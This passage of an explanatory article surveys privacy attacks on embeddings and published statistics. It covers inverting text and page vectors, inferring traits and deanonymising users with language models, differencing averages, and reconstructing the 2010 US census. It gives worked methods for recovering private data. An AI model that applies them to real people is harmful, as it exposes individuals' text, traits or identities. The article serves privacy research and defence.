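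Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

This is ordinary least squares, so the attacker can solve it directly, without further training. They then multiply every other stolen vector by W and pass the result to the decoder.

Chen and colleagues measured success with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, possibly with gaps. One leaked pair gave a score of about 10, and 1,000 pairs gave between 38 and 46, depending on the encoder. Random vectors scored 7. Vec2Text scored below 20 when trained on only the same 1,000 pairs.

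The decoder was one of ALGEN's main limits, since it scored only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own encoder. The attack also worked less well on kinds of text the decoder wasn't trained on. On ada-002 vectors from a second collection of texts, it scored 24 with a decoder trained on that collection and 19 with one trained on a different collection.

By 2025 there were also zero-shot attacks, which recover the key information in a text without an inversion model trained for the particular encoder. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) then removed the need for both training and leaked pairs. The attacker uses an existing language model to propose possible next words, embeds these candidates with their own encoder, and uses a matrix to convert the vectors into estimates of what the target's encoder would produce. They send a small share of the candidates to the target's encoder and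 use the embeddings it returns to improve the matrix. They keep the ten candidates that best combine fluent language with closeness to the stolen vector, then add the next word. The number of queries falls by a fifth in each round as the matrix improves.

On 200 web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text reached a Rouge-L score of 25.6, which is far from word-for-word recovery. ALGEN scored 13.7 and Vec2Text 8.3 in the same test, where each could learn from only 1,000 pairs taken from a different source.

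The limit of 1,000 pairs matters a great deal in this comparison. Kim and colleagues call the millions of pairs that Vec2Text requires a prohibitive assumption, yet anyone who can query an encoder can create pairs by embedding public texts. When the encoder is public, Zero2Text mainly saves the attacker training time and avoids the need to guess what kind of text is in the database. The access limits would constrain an attacker if the encoder's owner allowed only a few queries. If the owner allowed none, an attacker would need a method like ALGEN and some leaked pairs.

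### Short prompts and commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes (November 2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Vec2Text on GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained new attack models for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages, then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long (about a dozen words). The table gives the percentage of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

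| Type of text | GTR-base (768 numbers) | Mistral (1,024 numbers) | OpenAI (1,536 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These percentages are lower than the 92 per cent from 2023 partly because the attack was much weaker. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate. In the 2023 experiments, keeping several candidates at least doubled the number of exact matches. An attacker who allowed more corrections and kept more candidates would probably recover more.

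The health-related texts were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "doctor" and "symptom". Many such prompts follow standard patterns, which may explain why they were the easiest to recover. The result does not show that medical records are easier to rebuild than other documents.

The study had no control in which the attack ran without the stolen vectors. This makes partial matches hard to interpret, because a language model can produce a typical health question without them. It is a smaller problem for exact matches, because an attacker without a vector can do no better than always guess the most common prompt. Unless nearly half of the health prompts were identical, most of the 47.4 per cent must have come from the vectors.

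In every category, the longer the encoder's vectors, the more texts the attack recovered. But the three encoders also differ in design and training, so vector length may not explain the result. The ranking also changes with the measure used. On paraphrased instructions, GTR-base had a BLEU score of 24.4 and Mistral only 13.8, although Mistral's vectors are longer. Elaasar and Lopes conclude that testing the effect of vector length would require comparing vectors of different lengths from the same model.

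### Pages stored as many vectors

Some search systems store many vectors for each document. For scanned pages, an encoder can divide each page into small squares, called patches, and compute a vector for each one. Merging these vectors saves space and lets researchers test directly whether a many-to-one step protects the page.

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, October 2026) describes an attack on a system that stores an average of 1,241 vectors per page. Each vector has 320 numbers and represents a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker has only these vectors, public encoders, and public documents for training.

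The attacker first has to work out which encoder produced the vectors. Liu and colleagues compared them with vectors that 13 public encoders produced for other pages, and identified the right encoder in all 26,000 tests. They also had to find the shape of the page. Neighbouring patches in the same column tend to have similar vectors, so the similarity between vectors peaks at intervals of one row. They used these peaks to find the right shape for 99.2 per cent of pages.

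The attack then uses an image generator with 337 million parameters, trained on about 683,000 public pages. The generator turns random noise into a picture of a page in 50 steps, guided by the stored vectors. Liu and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the results and counted how many of the original words it found. They also used each rebuilt page as a search query to see whether the original came first among 19,252 pages.

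| What the attacker has | Words recovered | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors in order | 47.4% | 98.4% |
| Vectors merged by a factor of 3 | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Vectors merged by a factor of 9 | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled vectors | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled vectors, with order estimated | 23.1% | 93.5% |
| Baseline: most similar training page | 23.4% | 19.9% |

The baseline is high because documents of the same kind share many words. The attack on the raw vectors still clearly beat it, and the gap was wider for numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, of which the attack recovered 45.0 per cent and the baseline 14.6 per cent. In one statistical table, 59 of the 60 numbers were right, and the other changed from 58 to 53. An attacker could not spot such a mistake from the rebuilt page alone. Liu and colleagues suggest generating several pages from the same vectors and trusting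 only what they have in common.

Pooling, which replaces groups of similar vectors with their averages, brought word recovery well below the baseline. Many different sets of vectors have the same average, just as many different sets of ages have the same sum. Search quality fell only slightly, to 99.2 per cent of its original level when pooling cut the number of vectors by a factor of three and to 97.8 per cent with a factor of nine.

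Shuffling the vectors had almost the same effect as pooling them, so these results are weaker support for pooling than they appear to be. Shuffling keeps every vector and hides only the order. For 1,241 vectors, the order accounts for about 11,000 bits, less than 0.2 per cent of what the index can hold at 16 bits per number. Almost all the information was still there after shuffling, but the attack could not use it.

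Liu and colleagues then largely undid the shuffling. The encoder uses the whole page to compute each vector, so the vector also contains clues about its patch's position. The researchers trained a model on public pages to estimate these positions, which took less than an hour. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, but they were accurate enough to raise the share of pages ranked first from 3.8 to 93.5 per cent. Recovering words requires more accurate positions, so word recovery rose only to the baseline, although the attack found more numbers, names and acronyms than the baseline did.

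The same method does not work directly on pooled vectors, because an average of several patches has no single position on the page. Inverting pooled vectors remains an open problem, and Liu and colleagues warn that their failure to do so is not evidence of safety. Their training results support this caution. The generators for pooled and shuffled vectors had nearly the same error throughout training, although the shuffled vectors contained far more information. The missing order may have been the main obstacle for both, in which case the experiment is weak evidence of how much information the averaging destroyed.

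A second encoder leaked less even without pooling. The same attack recovered only 7.9 per cent of the words from its raw vectors, below a baseline of 22.3 per cent, but the original page still ranked first 70.2 per cent of the time. Estimating the order of shuffled vectors also worked poorly, with the original ranking first only 11.2 per cent of the time. The training data did not cause the difference between the encoders, and Liu and colleagues could not say which property of the encoder did.

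### Images reduced to two numbers

Researchers could rebuild images from neural-network vectors well before they could rebuild text. Morris and colleagues cite attacks that recovered pictures from the final outputs of image classifiers, and faces from their embeddings. These vectors have many dimensions, but analysts often reduce each image to two numbers so they can plot a whole collection as dots on a chart.

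When each image is plotted as a dot on a chart, the dot's position is just two numbers, which at ordinary precision cannot hold a detailed photograph. However, some methods use the whole collection to determine how those numbers are computed, so the chart as a whole can reveal much more about an image than its own dot does. The clearest example is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images vary most and records how far each image lies along them.

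Suppose a hospital publishes a PCA chart of its scans, and an attacker has every scan except one. This attacker is unusually well informed, but differential privacy is meant to protect people even in this situation. Write xᵢ for the list of pixel values in scan i, v for one of the two PCA directions, scaled to length 1, and yᵢ for the position of scan i along v, measured from the average scan. By the definition of PCA,

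Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = λv, where λ = Σᵢ yᵢ²

The only unknown is the missing scan, x_m, so the attacker can solve for it:

x_m = (λv − Σ_{i≠m} yᵢxᵢ) / y_m

This gives every pixel of the scan, even though its own dot has only two coordinates. Take three images of two pixels each, with brightness values (13, 11), (7, 11) and (10, 8). The average image is (10, 10), and the main direction is v = (1, 0), so the positions are 3, −3 and 0. The position of the first image depends only on its first pixel. An attacker who knows the other two images computes λ = 18 and then

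x₁ = ((18, 0) − (−3)·(7, 11) − 0·(10, 8)) / 3 = (39, 33) / 3 = (13, 11)

The second pixel is recoverable because it helped determine the direction v. If the hospital does not publish v, an attacker with enough other scans can work out v from their positions. The calculation fails for an image at position 0, such as the third one here, unless the second direction gives a usable position. It also becomes unreliable if the hospital rounds the positions heavily.

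A random projection avoids this weakness because it computes two weighted sums of the pixels, using weights that don't depend on the images. An attacker who knows all the other scans has a better idea of what a scan looks like, but the chart still reveals only two weighted sums of the missing one.

Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange the dots so that similar images are close together. As with PCA, every image can affect the positions of the others, but no simple formula reverses the process. An attacker who knows every image but one could substitute many different images for the missing one, compute a chart for each, and train a neural network to reconstruct the missing image from the chart.

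### Where the attacks fail

Length is the most consistent obstacle for attacks on text. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 15 public datasets that it had not seen in training. They recovered 66 per cent of Quora questions exactly; the questions averaged 16 tokens. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, the reconstructions shared only about half their tokens with the originals. They did not test longer texts, although popular encoders accept thousands of tokens.

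Unpredictable text is also harder to rebuild, because the attack relies on a language model to fill in what it cannot recover from the vector. Seputis and Langerak tested this with real passwords from a 2015 leak, embedded with ada-002. They recovered 36 per cent of the easy passwords, which were often a name and a few digits, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones. The hard passwords averaged only 11 tokens, so length was not the main difficulty. The low results for code may have a similar cause, since the attack models were trained on ordinary web text.

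An attacker who expected passwords or code could train on them instead. For common passwords, they could try a list of leaked ones, as with hashed Social Security numbers, so the 36 per cent figure probably understates the risk for these passwords.

Pooling makes reconstruction harder by mixing details from different parts of the source. All three obstacles apply to the chat service that reduces a user's history to 64 numbers, since the history is long, partly unpredictable and merged into one vector. Here, the counting bound means that no attack can exactly recover a typical history. The bound doesn't rule out exact recovery of the passwords, the 81-token passages or the pooled pages, because their vectors have more than enough room for the text. A better attack could succeed on them, as estimating the order did on the shuffled pages.

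## What can be learned from a summary when its source cannot be rebuilt?

The chat service's 64 numbers are too few to rebuild a long history, but the service keeps them because they help it predict what a user will want. That is a reason to expect them to reveal other things about the user too. The argument has three steps:

1. An organisation keeps a summary because it predicts something, such as the user's next purchase.
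2. Sensitive traits, such as pregnancy or religion, often correlate with what the summary predicts.
3. The summary therefore often predicts the sensitive traits as well.

Developers train most user embeddings to predict behaviour, and the calculation a service performs with them is sometimes nearly the same as a privacy attack. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026), which describes a bank's customer-profiling system, notes that inferring attributes from purchases "shares structure with an attribute-inference attack". Summaries that exist only for comparison are an exception. For example, a company may store a hash computed from each file and a secret key, to check later that nobody has altered the file. Without the key, the hash can't be used to predict anything about the file's owner.

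Many sensitive traits correlate with behaviour because people's circumstances affect what they buy, read and write. New parents buy nappies, for instance, but some traits leave little trace. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong et al., 2026) studied the purchases of 5,027 US consumers who had answered a survey about their lives. The study tested whether purchases revealed who was a new parent or had moved house. It left out events such as divorce and changing jobs, because too few people reported them or they did not correlate with changes in the kinds of products people bought.

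The conclusion can also fail when both premises are true, because correlations do not always carry over. Suppose a shop's summary records only what a customer spends on groceries. It predicts total spending, and total spending correlates with having a baby because nappies are expensive. If parents and non-parents spend the same on groceries, the summary still reveals nothing about babies. More generally, let a be the correlation between a summary score and its target, and b the correlation between the target and the trait. The correlation between the score and the trait is then at least

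ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This is −0.28 when a = b = 0.6, so the score may be unrelated to the trait. If a rises to 0.9 while b stays at 0.6, it becomes 0.19, so the score and the trait must be correlated.

Encoders can also keep information their task does not need, as the rounding experiments on text embeddings showed. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites earlier work that calls this "overlearning". A summary may therefore reveal a trait that has little to do with its purpose.

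### How an attribute attack works

The attacker usually starts with people whose trait they already know, such as users who state their gender publicly. They collect these people's vectors and train a small classifier to predict the trait. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w·z + c)

where z is the vector, w is a list of learned weights, c is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The attacker checks the classifier on labelled people whom they left out of the training, then applies it to the stolen vectors.

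In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) used a more elaborate version on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attacker sees the 20 films recommended to each user and has other users' viewing records. The attacker trains a substitute recommender, uses it to extend each list to 50 films, and combines the films' 64-number embeddings into one vector per user. A classifier trained on these vectors guessed gender correctly for 76.4 per cent of users when nine users in ten had revealed theirs, and for 76.1 per cent when only one in ten had.

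About 71.7 per cent of the 6,040 users in this collection are men, so an attacker who always answered "male" would be right that often. The best attack was right 76.4 per cent of the time, an advantage over that baseline of only (0.764 − 0.717)/(1 − 0.717), or about 0.17. When the attacker knew only which films the recommender had suggested, the best classifier was right 71.0 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always answering "male".

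Such attacks need a stronger baseline than a coin flip. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Hayder (2026) used ten recommended films to guess the gender of users in a smaller MovieLens collection and was right for 71 per cent of them. Replacing the recommendations with random films reduced accuracy to 52 per cent, so the recommendations clearly influenced the guesses. But about 71 per cent of the collection's users are men, so the attack did no better than always answering "male". An attacker who combined the recommendations with the known share of men might have done better than either method.

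For rare traits, accuracy can miss serious leakage even when it is compared with the right baseline. Suppose 5 per cent of users are new parents, and one user's vector raises the probability that she is one to 30 per cent. The best guess is still "no", so the attacker's accuracy has not changed, but an advertiser or stalker has learned a lot. A better measure is lift, which is the share of people with the trait among those the attack ranks highest, divided by the share of people with the trait in the whole population.

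### Embeddings split into named features

Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, found a way to search user embeddings for a trait without labelled examples of it. They counted each consumer's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month periods and compressed the counts to 128 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

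u ≈ Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ

Here u is the user's vector, dⱼ is a direction that all users share, and wⱼ is the strength of that direction in this user. There were 512 directions, and about 23 were active in a typical vector. A language model named each direction by comparing the purchases of ten users who had it strongly with those of ten random users. One name was "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers". Anyone can then describe an audience in plain English, and a language model picks the relevant directions and ranks users by them.

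Of the 4,373 people in the life-event tests, 226 (5.2 per cent) had become parents that year and 21.5 per cent had moved house. The average lift over the two events was 5.30. The lift for moving house cannot exceed 1/0.215, or 4.65, so the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.95. At least 30 per cent of the 226 people the method ranked highest were therefore new parents.

The method did worse on MovieLens, where Kozaczuk and colleagues tried to find users by age, gender and occupation. On average, a random user with a given trait ranked above a random user without it 58 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Film choices may reveal little about these traits, although a classifier trained on labelled users might have found more.

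*POLAR* also needs no labelled users. It compares a user's vector with two lists of words, such as gun-safety terms and gun-rights terms, and tests whether the vector is significantly closer to one list. On an extremist forum, this test measured how strongly individual users' language aligned with slurs.

A company can also use named directions to protect its users. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that the company can find the sensitive ones and remove them, for example by subtracting wⱼdⱼ from each vector, but they did not test how well this works. The remaining directions may still reveal who is a new parent, because new parents buy more than baby products.

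### Vectors from an unknown encoder

Keeping an encoder secret may not protect stolen vectors, because attackers can sometimes work out which encoder produced them. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified a search system's encoder from a list of candidates by looking only at which documents the system returned.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the vector space of a known one. The attacker has a large collection of stolen vectors and knows only that they represent English text. The attacker has no matching pairs of text and vector and cannot run the encoder that produced the vectors, but can run their own encoder on other texts.

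Translation is possible because different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. Two texts about kidney disease are close together in both encoders' spaces and far from a text about football, although the coordinates are entirely different. The task is like aligning two maps of the same country that have no place names.

The attacker trains one network to translate stolen vectors into the known space and another to translate in the opposite direction. Both pass through a shared intermediate space. The training rewards translations that meet three main conditions:

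- A third network, the discriminator, cannot tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back returns roughly the original.
- Pairs of vectors that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained translators for 20 combinations of encoders, using a million vectors from each encoder. They then translated vectors of new texts and compared each with 8,192 vectors from the second encoder. The closest match came from the same text in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the encoders. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. It also required many stolen vectors. In one test, 50,000 gave 81 per cent correct matches, but 10,000 gave only 1 per cent.

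Once the vectors have been translated into the space of a known encoder, the attacker can embed the names of possible attributes and see which are closest. Jha and colleagues tried this on 8,192 medical records with 2,673 possible disease descriptions, and counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions was correct. When the two encoders came from different model families, the attack succeeded on 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with 3 to 20 per cent without translation. With vectors from the attacker's own encoder, the rate was 76 to 100 per cent. For tweets, where the closest of 19 topics had to be correct, the rate was 24 to 38 per cent with translated vectors, about the same as with vectors from the attacker's own encoder.

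The medical figures are hard to interpret as a measure of leakage without a baseline, because an attacker who always named the ten most common diseases might also succeed often. The gain from translation is better evidence, since translation at least doubled the success rate in most combinations.

Jha and colleagues also tried to reconstruct 50 Enron emails. The reconstructions were far from exact, but for some combinations of encoders, a language model judged that up to 80 per cent of them revealed something about the original, such as a name or a lunch order. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aims to simplify this kind of translation with linear transformations.

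### Matching the same person elsewhere

Linkage requires far less information than reconstruction because the attacker only has to tell one person from another. Twenty bits can give each of a million users a different label, whereas the chat history contained about 300,000 bits.

Suppose two services each have a million users and summarise every user in 16 numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels. For simplicity, assume that all levels are equally common and that the numbers are independent. An attacker has Ann's vector from one service and wants to find her in the other. Her behaviour differs slightly between the two, so the attacker accepts any vector in which all 16 numbers are within one level of hers. A stranger passes this test on one number with probability at most 3/10, so the expected number of strangers who pass on all 16 is at most

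10⁶ × 0.3¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

If exactly one vector matches, it is almost certainly Ann's, even though the 16 numbers hold only 53 bits, less than 0.02 per cent of her history. With eight numbers, up to 66 strangers would also match on average, leaving the attacker with a shortlist. Real users resemble each other more than this example assumes, so a reliable match takes more numbers. The two services must also use the same encoder, unless the attacker can translate between their encoders.

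Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing names and links from the forum accounts. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, and an encoder turned each summary into a vector. Using only the distances between vectors, they found 26.3 per cent of the people when they required 90 per cent of matches to be correct, and 4.4 per cent when they required 99 per cent.

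Another test split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into two periods separated by a year. For about 80 per cent of users, the vector from the later period was among the 15 closest to their earlier one, out of 10,000 candidates. Random guessing would achieve 0.15 per cent. The vectors were much better for producing a shortlist than for picking the right person from it. A language model could often identify that person by reading summaries of the shortlisted people, but an attacker with only vectors would not have those summaries.

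Rates for ordinary user embeddings may be lower than these. The language model wrote its summaries to capture identifying details, and the LinkedIn users had openly linked their two accounts, so they may have been less careful about privacy than most. But Lermen and colleagues point out that people become easier to match as they share more.

An attacker can also identify people through vectors that describe products instead of users. Beková and Alves studied a recommender that shares item embeddings without the items' names. They used six public encoders, which produce vectors of 384 or 768 numbers, on popular films and books. The attacker embeds public titles, or descriptions written by a language model, and ranks them by similarity to each unnamed vector. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct item, so it is 1 if the right title always comes first. Random guessing among 5,000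 items scores about 0.002. The table gives the range over the six encoders for 5,000 films.

| Text behind the shared vectors | Attacker has titles | Attacker has descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.91–0.99 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Description only | 0.69–0.88 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Description without identifying details | 0.06–0.09 | 0.32–0.37 |

For 5,000 books, the scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.90, also far above chance. Removing identifying details helped most against an attacker who had only titles, but it also made the recommender's predictions worse.

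Beková and Alves then used the item vectors to identify people. Their attacker knows how a target rated a few films and searches the anonymous ratings table for a user who gave the same ratings to similar items. The correct user's rank improved rapidly as the attacker knew more ratings. Most of the identifying information in this attack is in the uncompressed ratings table. The item vectors let the attacker work out which films the ratings refer to.

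### Population facts and individual leakage

Defenders of a release may reply that inferring a trait from a statistical pattern does not violate anyone's privacy. Ten researchers, including three of the four who introduced differential privacy, argued this in 2021 in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. In their example, if someone tells us that Mr S smokes, we can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer without seeing his medical data.

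The researchers were responding to a study that predicted voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. For about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina, predictions based on differentially private census data seemed as accurate as those based on the 2010 census data. The study described this as a failure of privacy protection. The researchers replied that differential privacy is meant to preserve population patterns like this one while hiding what any individual contributed.

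This reply is right about the pattern, but it does not excuse releasing a vector computed from one person's data. In the smoking example, we already know from another source that Mr S smokes, whereas someone who steals an embedding learns that fact from the vector itself.

Suppose 20 per cent of people over 60 have diabetes. An attacker who knows only that Alice is over 60 would put her chance of having it at 20 per cent. The attacker then obtains her vector and learns from a classifier that 60 per cent of people over 60 with similar vectors have diabetes. The rise from 20 to 60 per cent is individual leakage, even if Alice's data played no part in training the classifier. The classifier contains only facts about the population, but the attacker needed Alice's vector to apply them to her in this way.

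To measure leakage from one person's summary, a tester should therefore compare two attackers who have the same labelled examples and the same background knowledge about the target, and give the summary to only one of them. Sharing the examples helps keep general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from being counted as leakage. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that simply comparing beliefs before and after a release counts such knowledge as a privacy violation.

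A release computed from many people's records needs a second comparison, between a version that includes the target's record and one that leaves it out. If the attacker does equally well with both, the release has revealed a fact about the population. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, studied trained models, which are releases of this kind. They first asked whether having the model helped the attacker at all. In one experiment, the attacker had partial hospital records from Texas and picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of correct picks by the number of complete records the attacker already had from the same population.

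| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Can query the model | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Can inspect the model's internals | 64 | 51 | 50 |

Inspecting the model doubled the success rate of an attacker who had 50 records but added almost nothing for one who had 5,000. Jayaraman and Evans found that most attacks of this kind worked equally well on people whose records were not in the training data, so attackers were mainly learning about the population. Training with differential privacy did not prevent these inferences. Jayaraman and Evans agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that a model is still a privacy risk if it lets someone infer more about an individual.

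The two kinds of inference need different remedies. Deleting Alice's vector before anyone steals it would keep the attacker's estimate at 20 per cent. Removing her record from the classifier's training data would barely change the 60 per cent figure, because the classifier would learn the same pattern from other people's records.

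## Does averaging many people's records protect each person?

A single average of many people's records usually reveals little about any one person. If the chat service publishes the average of 1,000 users' vectors, each with 64 numbers, an attacker trying to recover the individual vectors has 64,000 unknowns and only 64 equations. In general, n records of d numbers give nd unknowns and d equations. Many different sets of records therefore have the same average, just as many sets of three ages have the same sum. Other schemes also rely on mixing. InstaHide, for example, blends private images before sharing them.

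A single average can expose people in special cases. If it shows that 100 per cent of a group answered yes to a question, anyone who sees it learns every member's answer. An attacker who knows 99 of 100 records can calculate the total from the average, subtract the known records and get the last one exactly. Such cases are uncommon in large groups, but organisations seldom publish only one average.

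### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose a company reports that its 100 employees earn £41,000 on average. Ben leaves, and the next report gives an average of £40,900 for the remaining 99. Anyone who knows that only Ben left can work out his salary:

100 × £41,000 − 99 × £40,900 = £50,900

This is a differencing attack. Neither average reveals Ben's salary on its own, and a rule against publishing averages of fewer than 50 people would allow both. Rounding the averages to the nearest pound barely helps, because the attacker's answer is still within £100 of the truth. Rounding to the nearest £100 could make the answer wrong by up to £9,950. Changes in other people's pay also make it less accurate. If the other 99 salaries changed independently between the reports, by amounts with a standard deviation of £500, the answer would typically be off by about £5,000.

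The same subtraction works on vectors. If the chat service publishes an average every month and only Ben leaves, the attacker gets Ben's 64 numbers, with some error if the other users' vectors changed. The attacker can use these numbers for attribute inference or linkage. If someone joins as Ben leaves, the two averages reveal only the difference between the two people's vectors. But an attacker who signs up as the new user knows one of those vectors and can compute Ben's.

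### How many answers are too many?

Small errors in the published figures would spoil a simple subtraction, but they don't protect people if there are enough figures. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved this for a database in which each of n people has one secret bit xᵢ, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker names a group S, and the curator returns an answer a(S) that is within E of the true count:

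|a(S) − Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ| ≤ E

The curator can choose the errors in any way within this limit.

Suppose the attacker gets an answer, accurate to within E, for every possible group. They look for a list of bits, y, that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Now take the group of people whose bit is 1 in y but 0 in the true list. The group's count under y exceeds its true count by the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a bit that is 0 in y but 1 in the true list. The list y is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96 per cent of the bits right.

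Nobody can ask about all 2^10,000 groups, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that about n(log n)² random groups are enough to recover nearly all the bits when E is much smaller than √n. To see why, suppose y is wrong about k people, and each random group includes each person with probability one half. The count under y then typically differs from the true count by at least about √k/2. If k is a fixed share of n, √k/2 is much larger than 2E, so each random group has a good chance of ruling y out.

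For example, suppose there are 10,000 people and each answer is off by at most 1. A list that is wrong about 100 or more people fits the answer for a random group with probability at most 0.383. There are 2^10,000 possible lists, so after 7,500 random groups, the expected number of such lists that fit every answer is below 2^−390. Any list that fits all the answers is therefore almost certainly right about more than 99 per cent of people.

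The attacker can use Dinur and Nissim's method instead of trying the lists one by one. It lets each bit be any number between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities) to find numbers that fit all the answers, and rounds them to 0 or 1. Allowing fractions adds lists to rule out, so the proof needs more groups than the example above.

For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or one percentage point of the whole group. Errors well below one point protect almost nobody if enough answers are given. The article *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reports that Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, in their textbook, call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which holds that too many overly accurate answers destroy privacy. Because the harm comes from the answers combined, an organisation can't judge a new release without considering everything it has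 already published about the same people.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows who is in each group, which is often unrealistic. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, notes that one extension of the theorem to ordinary published tables assumes the attacker already has everyone's full record except for the secret attribute. The attack also requires thousands of figures about the same people, but national statistics offices publish that many.

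### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 308.7 million people it counted in 2010. Many of these statistics described a single census block, which could have just one resident. The Bureau swapped some households between areas before it made the tables, and otherwise relied on aggregation to protect people's privacy.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, used published counts to rebuild a record of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Each count is a sum over the unknown records, so the tables form a large system of equations that commercial software can solve for whole-number solutions.

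One block in Alabama had 16 residents. The tables count one man aged 67 to 69, one White man in that age range, and no Hispanic residents. A neighbour who knows the man's age can therefore work out that he was recorded as White and non-Hispanic, although no single table combines race, ethnicity, age and sex. The tables determine the other 15 residents' records in the same way.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to earlier results from this project. He applied the many-to-one argument to census tables, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so nobody should trust any one of them. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much two reconstructions of the same block could differ. In 70 per cent of occupied blocks, which had 97 million residents, only one set of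 records fits the tables when ages are sorted into 38 groups. Attackers can confirm this because the calculation uses only public tables. Nationwide, at most 20.1 per cent of the reconstructed records can differ from the file behind the tables.

Muralidhar's objection is stronger for exact ages, which the tables often don't determine. The rebuilt records matched the original census responses for 91.9 per cent of people when age only had to fall in the right group, but for 46.6 per cent when it had to be exact.

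Adding tables left fewer possible solutions. An earlier version of the attack used 32 sets of tables, which left only one possible solution for the records of 82.9 million people. Adding two more sets with details about race did the same for another 14.3 million.

#### Could an attacker just guess?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had not compared its early results with guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46.48 per cent of its rebuilt records matched someone on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper drew ages and sexes at random, assigned each record the most common race and ethnicity on its block, and estimated that 40.9 per cent of these records would match. Many random records match because blocks can be large. On a block of about 250 people,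 a random combination of age and sex matches at least one resident about three times in four.

Abowd and colleagues later added such baselines to a harder test. Their attacker has a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages, and uses the rebuilt records to infer each person's race and ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of correct inferences when the attacker's list is accurate. The "unusual residents" do not have the most common race and ethnicity on their block, are the only resident of their sex and age group there, and live on a block whose reconstruction has only one solution.

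| Method | Everyone | Unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Commonest answer on the block | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 66.3 | 20.2 |

The critics were right about the population as a whole, where the rebuilt records did barely better than guessing the most common answer on each block. With less accurate lists bought from marketing companies, guessing did better, at 45.9 per cent against 41.2 per cent for the rebuilt records. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that predicting the majority answer on a block is ordinary statistical inference, not an attack.

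But guessing fails for residents with unusual answers, whom an average should hide. Always guessing the most common answer is bound to be wrong for them, so a random guess is the fairer comparison. The random guess was right for 20.2 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the rebuilt records. Of the 3.4 million people in this group, the attack made an inference about 2.4 million and was right about 2.3 million. Most of the attack's advantage over random guessing is individual leakage, because it depends on the tables including the person's own response.

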